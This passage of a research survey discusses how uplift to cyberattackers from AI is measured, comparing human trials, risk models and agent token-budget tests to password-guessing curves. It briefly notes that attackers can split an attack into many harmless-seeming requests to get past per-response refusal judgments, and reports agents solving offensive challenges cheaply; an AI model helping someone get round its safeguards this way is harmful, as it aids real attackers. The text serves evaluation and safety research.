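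What counts as one attempt is also less clear for an agent. It could be a single command, a submitted solution or a whole run from a fresh start. Whole runs can be independent if the agent keeps no memory between them, but the agent may test and correct its work many times within each run.

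## How is cyberattack uplift measured now, and what would a guessing curve add?

Researchers measure how much AI helps cyberattackers by running trials with people, asking experts for estimates and testing AI agents on practice targets. The results come in points, percentages, hours and dollars, which don't convert into one another. A guessing curve would compare attackers with and without AI on the same targets at many budgets. Agent tests already produce curves of nearly the same form, but they usually don't include a curve for an attacker without AI, which is needed to calculate uplift.

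### Trials with and without a model

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a cyber trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) between September 2025 and January 2026. In the trial, 157 people attempted three chains of tasks, each chain making up a complete attack. Half could use leading models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI.

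On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among participants with technical skills. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Among those who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. The differences in speed and most of the differences in completion rate were not statistically significant.

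That doesn't mean the uplift was zero. If half of the participants were novices, each group would have had about 40 of them. Two groups of that size with the same true completion rate of 50% would differ by 18 points or more roughly one time in ten. The speed figures also leave out everyone who didn't finish, so if AI enables slower people to finish, their times make it look less helpful.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue. Refusals reduced the benefit. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

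Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, using models available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20, from prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity. Participants in the trial had eight hours and the help of a chatbot. The retest had no control group of its own, but it shows that the lack of uplift on the harder chains held for 2025 chatbots but not for the agents that followed.

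*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial that did give people an agent. It studied penetration testing, in which people attack a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The researchers formed 20 pairs of testers with similar experience and randomly gave one person in each pair Claude Code running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each tester had eight hours with an identical copy of the network. Experts scored each proven finding from 1 point for information alone to 8 for complete control of a target.

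| Measure | Without the model | With the model | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 2.5 |
| Median score | 13 | 56.5 | 4.3 |
| Mean number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 2.7 |
| Mean number of targets with a finding | 2.55 | 5.70 | 2.2 |
| Share of testers with a finding on the internal network | 15% | 65% | 4.3 |
| Highest individual score | 158 | 135 | 0.85 |

The tester with the model had both a higher score and more findings in 18 of the 20 pairs, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the size of the uplift depends on the measure and on the scoring scheme. Serious findings rose by a factor of 2.3 and lesser ones by a factor of 3.9, so a scheme that gave lesser findings more points would show more uplift.

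Yu and colleagues also let the agent work alone. It scored 76 points, more than the average tester who used it, but never got into the internal network. Of the 20 testers with the model, 13 got in. The testers seem to have added nothing to the agent's score but a lot to how deep the attack went. This was only one run, though, and if the agent alone got in as often as those testers did, a single run would still fail 35% of the time.

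### Estimating the chance of success

Trials cover a few exercises on practice systems. To estimate the effect on real attacks, Murray and colleagues modeled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They define efficacy uplift as

efficacy uplift = chance of success with AI ÷ chance of success without AI

They divide each attack into steps that must all succeed, such as gaining access and moving to other computers. The chance of success is then

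P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | step 2) × …

Murray and colleagues estimated the baseline from historical data and expert review. To estimate the chance with AI, they described a benchmark task and asked how likely an attacker would be to succeed at each step if their AI could solve that task.

In this model, small improvements at different steps multiply. Suppose an attack has four steps, each with a 50% chance of success, so that 6.25% of attacks succeed. If AI raises the chance at every step to 60%, about 13% of attacks succeed, and the efficacy uplift is 2.1. If it raises the chance at just one step to 75%, the uplift is 1.5.

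In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated efficacy uplift from late-2025 AI was above 1. But most of the estimates came from a language model playing five different cybersecurity experts. Nine human experts assessed one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, and their estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the language model's. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

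The ratio is similar to dividing one β-success-rate by another. As with guessers A and B, the result may differ at another budget. The ratio is also unstable when the baseline is close to zero, as it was for the harder chains in the RAND trial, and it is undefined if nobody succeeds without AI.

An attacker may also gain even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed, so Murray and colleagues calculate volume uplift separately, from the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. For example, if AI lowers the success rate from 4% to 3% but triples the number of attacks, efficacy uplift is 0.75, but successful attacks increase to 2.25 times the original number.

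### Agents with different budgets

Tests of agents come closer to a guessing curve. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, record how many tokens an agent has used when it first solves a task. For tasks that are either solved or not, the height of their curve at t tokens is

S(t) = runs that succeed within t tokens ÷ all runs

A guessing curve has the same formula, with accounts in place of runs and guess numbers in place of token counts. A password has a fixed position in a guess list, but an agent may need 4 million tokens in one run of a task and 20 million in the next, so McFadyen and colleagues run each task five times. In this respect, an agent resembles a guesser that samples its guesses at random.

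AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* includes data on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the attacker has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. All ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, and about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. A run with the higher limit cost around $10 on average, so ordinary attackers can afford these budgets.

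Longer attacks show the same pattern. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, and found no plateau.

More tokens don't always help, though. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit the token limit in about 81% of its failures on the capture-the-flag benchmark Cybench, but a much larger budget hardly improved its success rate. A run that hits the limit may have been close to a solution or stuck, and researchers can only find out by continuing it.

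In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) measured the budget in dollars. They ran agents on 39 Cybench challenges, three times each, usually with a cap of $2.10 per run. They then replayed the records and counted a run as failed if it had cost more than $0.80.

| Model | Solved for up to $0.80 | Solved with the full budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% |
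| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% |

DeepSeek's lead over Claude shrinks from 20.5 points to 11.9 as the budget rises, so a single score would hide much of the comparison.

The curves also include the effect of safeguards. Claude Fable 5 refused every run and scored 0%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% at first and 87.2% after OpenAI verified the researchers' account, although other things may have changed between the tests. An attacker without a verified account might get little help from a model that scores well for researchers.

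### Cost per success

Irregular, which worked with AISI on its study, suggests another figure, cost per success. This is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an agent makes five runs at a task. Four would succeed after 4, 5, 8 and 20 million tokens, and the fifth would never succeed:

| Token limit per run | Successes | Tokens used in all five runs | Tokens per success |
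| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 million | 1 | 20 million | 20 million |
| 5 million | 2 | 24 million | 12 million |
| 8 million | 3 | 33 million | 11 million |
| 20 million | 4 | 57 million | 14.3 million |
| 50 million | 4 | 87 million | 21.8 million |

A low limit stops nearly all the runs too early, while a high one lets the run with no chance of succeeding use most of the tokens. AISI and Irregular found the same fall and rise in their data.

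The average number of tokens used per success is closely related to α-guesswork, the average number of guesses per account when the attacker gives up on some accounts. With a limit of 8 million tokens, the five runs use an average of 6.6 million each. Dividing this by the 60% success rate gives 11 million tokens per success. Bonneau's conversion of α-guesswork to bits also starts by dividing the average number of guesses by the success rate.

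The cost per solved challenge needs to be reported with a success rate. In the main comparison by Kassianik and colleagues, the lowest cost per solved Cybench challenge was $0.42, for GPT-5.6 Sol in the test where it solved only 9.4% of the challenges. Its refusals cost almost nothing, and the few challenges it solved were cheap.

### Success curves beside guessing curves

The two kinds of curve look alike, but they differ in what the researchers put into them:

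| | Guessing curve | Agent's success curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horizontal axis | Guesses per account | Tokens, dollars, turns or tool calls per run |
| Baseline | Another guesser, or limits for an ideal attacker | Usually another model, rarely a person without AI |
| Set of targets | Passwords from a leak | Exercises chosen by researchers |
| Checker | Exact match | Hidden flag, test program, milestones or automatic judge |
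| Cost per attempt | Nearly constant for a given hash | Varies with the model, the task and the length of the run |
| Stopping rule | Success, lockout or guess cutoff | Success, refusal, repetition or a limit on tokens, money or time |

The choice of axis can change how two agents compare. With the same cap, DeepSeek v4 Flash made seven times as many tool calls per run as GPT-5.5 but cost only 25% more per solved challenge, so it looks much less efficient when measured by tool calls than by cost. Prices also change, so a curve in dollars may soon be out of date even if the agent stays the same.

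The axis also doesn't show how the agent divides its budget. An agent can spend 10 million tokens on one long run or on ten short ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that spreading the budget over several runs helped most on question-and-answer tasks and least on tasks where the agent changes a working environment. *CT0* (2026), which presents a cybersecurity model, therefore argues that the best result of several attempts can't go on the same axis as the result of one attempt under a fixed budget.

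The largest obstacle to measuring uplift with these curves is the lack of a baseline. Password researchers can run an old guesser and a new one on the same passwords, but researchers studying AI agents would have to recruit people to attempt the same tasks without AI and record how long each one took. Cybench lists the fastest human team's solve time for each challenge, but these times describe the best competitors, not a typical attacker.

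AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, agents needed more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and a one-hour task took millions. This helps researchers choose a token budget, but it doesn't show what share of attackers would finish the task without AI.

What the vertical axis measures depends on the targets. A leak contains passwords that real people used, so the share guessed is evidence about accounts on that website. But solving 94% of Cybench's practice tasks doesn't mean that an agent could break into 94% of companies. Practice tasks can also become too easy to distinguish the best models. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in one of its cyber test suites, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

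Old public exercises have a further weakness. Models may have seen the answers in training, which is like testing a password guesser on passwords from its training data. Kassianik and colleagues gave models the questions from a public exercise in investigating attacks, without the data needed to answer them, and Claude Opus 4.8 still earned half of the points.

The checker may help the agent as well as score it. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit up to 999 answers in a run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, repeated attempts added 25.2 percentage points when the agent learned whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when it didn't. An attacker trying to log in gets this feedback from the login page, but one trying to stay hidden on a network may not know whether an attempt has set off an alarm.

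In a real attack, the defender can also end the run. A guess budget can reflect a login page's limit on attempts, but most agent tests have no defender. Sperisen and colleagues say that evaluations now need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, even though this makes tests more complex and expensive and makes the results depend on the defenders' skill.

### Skill, planning and attacks with several steps

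An attack most resembles password guessing when it is a search, such as trying passwords against a stolen file or generating programs until one passes a test. The resemblance is weaker when a person directs the work, because a password guesser makes the same guesses whoever runs it. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, people who used similar numbers of tokens could get very different results from the same model. Participants intervened 1,131 times in total, and in 48% of those interventions they told the agent what to do next. A curve over tokens doesn't measure how good those instructions were.

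People also change during an attack. The novices in the RAND trial gained skills and motivation early on, which may have kept them going on later tasks. A guess number doesn't capture the decision to keep going. If AI leads people to attempt attacks they would never have attempted otherwise, a curve based on existing attackers will also leave them out.

Planning raises a different problem because the targets aren't fixed in advance. A tester who finds a password on one machine may use it to enter another and look for new weaknesses there. In password guessing, a failed guess at one account gives no information about the next. Later attempts can also depend on somebody else's earlier ones. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model save time and money by using what a different model had left behind on the target.

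Averaging partial progress can hide how often an attack succeeds. Suppose one agent always completes 16 steps of a 32-step attack, while another completes all 32 in half of its runs and none in the rest. Both average 50% progress. An attacker who needs the final step would never succeed with the first agent but would succeed half the time with the second. Password researchers don't have this problem, because knowing half of a password doesn't open the account.

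Rating each answer separately isn't enough either. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) had experts judge how much of an attack a single response would carry out and how much expertise that work would otherwise take. But they warn that an attacker can split an attack into many requests that each seem to contribute little.

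### What counts as material uplift

Some companies' safety frameworks set their thresholds at "material uplift" over publicly available tools. The phrase specifies a baseline but not how large the uplift has to be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, found that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

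Researchers can settle such questions before a trial begins. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, did this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They specified who counts as a non-expert, which stages of an attack the trial covers, what the control group may use and how experts score the plans. They interpret material uplift as uplift that is both statistically significant and of meaningful size.

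Both conditions are necessary because statistical significance depends on the number of participants. A very large trial could detect an uplift too small to matter, and a small trial could miss a dangerous one. Someone still has to decide how large an uplift must be to be meaningful.

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) also proposes that researchers describe the attacker beforehand, much as medical researchers publish their analysis plan before a trial. The description covers technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Money and time could be the horizontal axis of a curve, but the other four would require a separate curve for each kind of attacker.

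### The case for and against one standard figure

The trials, risk models and agent tests described here don't use guess numbers as a general unit of uplift, but some of the researchers behind them want more standardization. Aguirre and colleagues call for standard uplift benchmarks in cybersecurity and for rules requiring developers to report the uplift their models may provide. A regulator could use a common measure to compare two models or check whether a new version had crossed a threshold. Murray and colleagues say that publishing numbers, even uncertain ones, lets experts see exactly where they disagree.

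The main argument against a single uplift figure is that it would depend on choices readers can't see. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, the same 40 people produced average uplifts between 2.2 and 4.3. In the RAND trial, the estimate for novices was more than three times the estimate for technical participants.

AISI's time horizon, another summary figure, also depends on the token budget. It is the length of task that a model can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. It also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. A regulator who saw only the results from the smaller budget would have underestimated both the models' abilities and the speed of progress. AISI therefore recommends reporting the whole curve.

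Standard test conditions are easier to justify than a single standard measure. Two uplift figures are comparable if their tests use the same kind of attacker, baseline, targets, checker and budget, whether the result is a percentage, a ratio or a cost. Even for passwords, where most of these conditions are simpler, Bonneau suggested two benchmarks instead of one.
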